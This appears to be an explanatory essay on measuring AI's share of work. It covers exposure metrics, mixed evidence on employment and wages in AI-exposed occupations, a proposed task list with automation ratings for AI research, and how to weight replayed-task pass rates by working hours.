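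Observed exposure still doesn't measure how much work AI does. It counts a task as covered once use is common enough, even if people still do most of the task themselves. Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, but the share of their work that AI does could be far lower. In some occupations the score could instead be too low, because it counts only use of Claude and not other companies' models. In January, before introducing this measure, Anthropic (2026) published estimates of how complex people's tasks are, how much autonomy they give Claude and how often it succeeds. Combining those estimates with observed exposure would help separate use from completed work.

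### Whether exposure predicts employment

The evidence so far is mixed on whether exposed occupations lose jobs, and it depends on whose jobs and which outcome researchers look at. One might expect such losses if exposure measured automation well.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations, after adjusting for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assists with it, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology firms.

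Anthropic found no clear increase in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI in a household survey, using a method that could have detected a rise of roughly one percentage point. However, people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. The two findings are compatible because the survey doesn't count a graduate who never gets a first programming job as an unemployed programmer, and that graduate may have gone back to school or taken other work.

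The findings on pay conflict more sharply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies adjusted mainly through employment rather than compensation. By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026) found slower growth in real wages where people used AI more, but no detectable effect on employment. Their study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, came from the investment firm Apollo and covered 321 occupations. An average over workers of all ages could easily hide a fall in employment among the youngest, which might explain why Edlich and Slok detected no employment effect, but not why the two studies differ on wages.

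Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. In October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). That same month, Smith (2026) reported in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, mainly because of workers without a bachelor's degree. An occupation's exposure is the same for the men and women in it, so something else must explain the gap.

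The link between exposure and projected job growth also depends on how exposure is measured. Anthropic compared exposure with the US government's job projections for 2024 to 2034 and found that projected growth was 0.6 points lower for each additional 10 points of observed exposure. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings alone had no relationship with projected growth. This is a modest reason to prefer measures that include real use, although it rests on projections rather than actual job growth.

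Even a perfect measure of what AI can do might predict employment badly. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 921 occupations and warns against treating exposure as a forecast of displacement. Customers may want a person, somebody may have to be accountable, or lower costs may raise demand so much that companies hire more people. The model in Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026) separates the effect of higher productivity across a whole firm from changes in what each type of worker does. In task-chain models, automating one task can also change the value of neighboring tasks. A company therefore can't use its own headcount to check a replay score. If AI does 30% of the old work and demand grows to match, the number of engineers may not change.

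### Tasks that join the list later

Any fixed list of tasks goes out of date, because people whose work a machine takes over often start doing something else. Economists call this the reinstatement effect. To study it, David Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles and found that most people now work in specialties added after 1940. New specialties tended to appear where technology made an occupation's output more valuable or where demand for it grew.

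Eloundou and colleagues also cite this research for the finding that occupations exposed to automation tend to be exposed to augmentation too. A technology that takes over some of an occupation's tasks often also makes workers in that occupation more useful.

Suppose a job consists of ten equal tasks and AI takes over four. The workers use the freed time for four new tasks, such as checking agents' work. It is then correct to say both that AI does 40% of the tasks on the original list and that it does none of the tasks on a list updated to show what people now do.

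Chan and colleagues see a similar risk in staff surveys. Once AI has fully taken over a task, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and stop reporting the time it saves them. A company that wants to track automation over several years would have to keep its old task list and score it alongside each new one.

### A task list for AI research

O\*NET's descriptions are too broad to be of much use for judging a replay at an AI company. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) identifies the closest occupation as computer and information research scientist, which has 15 tasks. The first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software," would cover almost anything an AI researcher does.

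Epoch AI proposes a list of more than 60 tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for instance, consists of monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task if AI would plausibly automate two parts of it at very different times. This is a sensible rule for measuring automation, because an average over a task that is half easy and half impossible for AI wouldn't accurately describe either half.

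Each task also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | Role of AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a broad request, with a person supervising |
| 5 | Works with little or no human involvement |

Unlike the exposure labels, the scale separates AI that saves time from AI that does the work, so an E1 task could have any rating from 2 to 5. Level 4, which Epoch AI calls "leads", closely matches the standard behind Anthropic's figure of 26% for work that Claude led. OpenAI has used the taxonomy to sort its agents' output.

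Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and asks researchers to correct the list. It also expects the list to become outdated. AI systems may not need to write memos summarizing their findings if they can share information in other ways, and they might make progress by methods that don't resemble human research. Epoch AI says a list based on how people work would then miss what mattered.

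### Finding the hours behind each task

A list can show that a replay contains no experiment design, but weighting the results also requires knowing how many hours people spend designing experiments. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and one of them could provide this figure. Software would record how much time researchers spend on activities such as writing code, designing experiments, analyzing results and attending meetings, as well as instructing AI and reviewing its output.

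They suggest reporting both the median and the mean for each activity. A company needs the mean to set weights. Researchers may reasonably object to screen-monitoring software, which would also miss the hours they spend thinking about a problem away from the computer.

Here is how an invented research team could use such data:

| Activity | Share of working hours | Share of replayed tasks | Pass rate |
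|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 25% | 90% | 80% |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 15% | 10% | 60% |
| Designing experiments | 15% | 0% | Unknown |
| Analyzing results | 15% | 0% | Unknown |
| Meetings, reading and other work | 30% | 0% | Unknown |

Counting every replayed task once gives a pass rate of 78%. Weighting the first two activities by their hours lowers it to 72.5%, because monitoring makes up a much larger share of working hours than of the replayed tasks. But those two activities make up only 40% of all working hours. Successes on them account for 29% of all working hours, so the automation share could be anywhere from 29% to 89%, depending on how AI would do on the other activities.

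Even the 29% depends on the assumption that AI would do as well on all of the team's coding as on the coding that could be replayed. If the filters kept only changes with good tests, the 80% in the first row is probably too high, and changing the weights of the rows would not correct it.

The table shows that further testing would help most with analyzing results, where a small test of AI's ability could narrow the range by up to 15 points. A team may already have the material for this test in its own researchers' past analyses. It could sample these at random, give an agent the original data and question, and have a colleague judge the answer without knowing who wrote it. Chan and colleagues suggest similar random sampling for a metric on errors in AI-generated work, drawing on pull requests, analyses of experimental data and logs of how someone monitored a training run.
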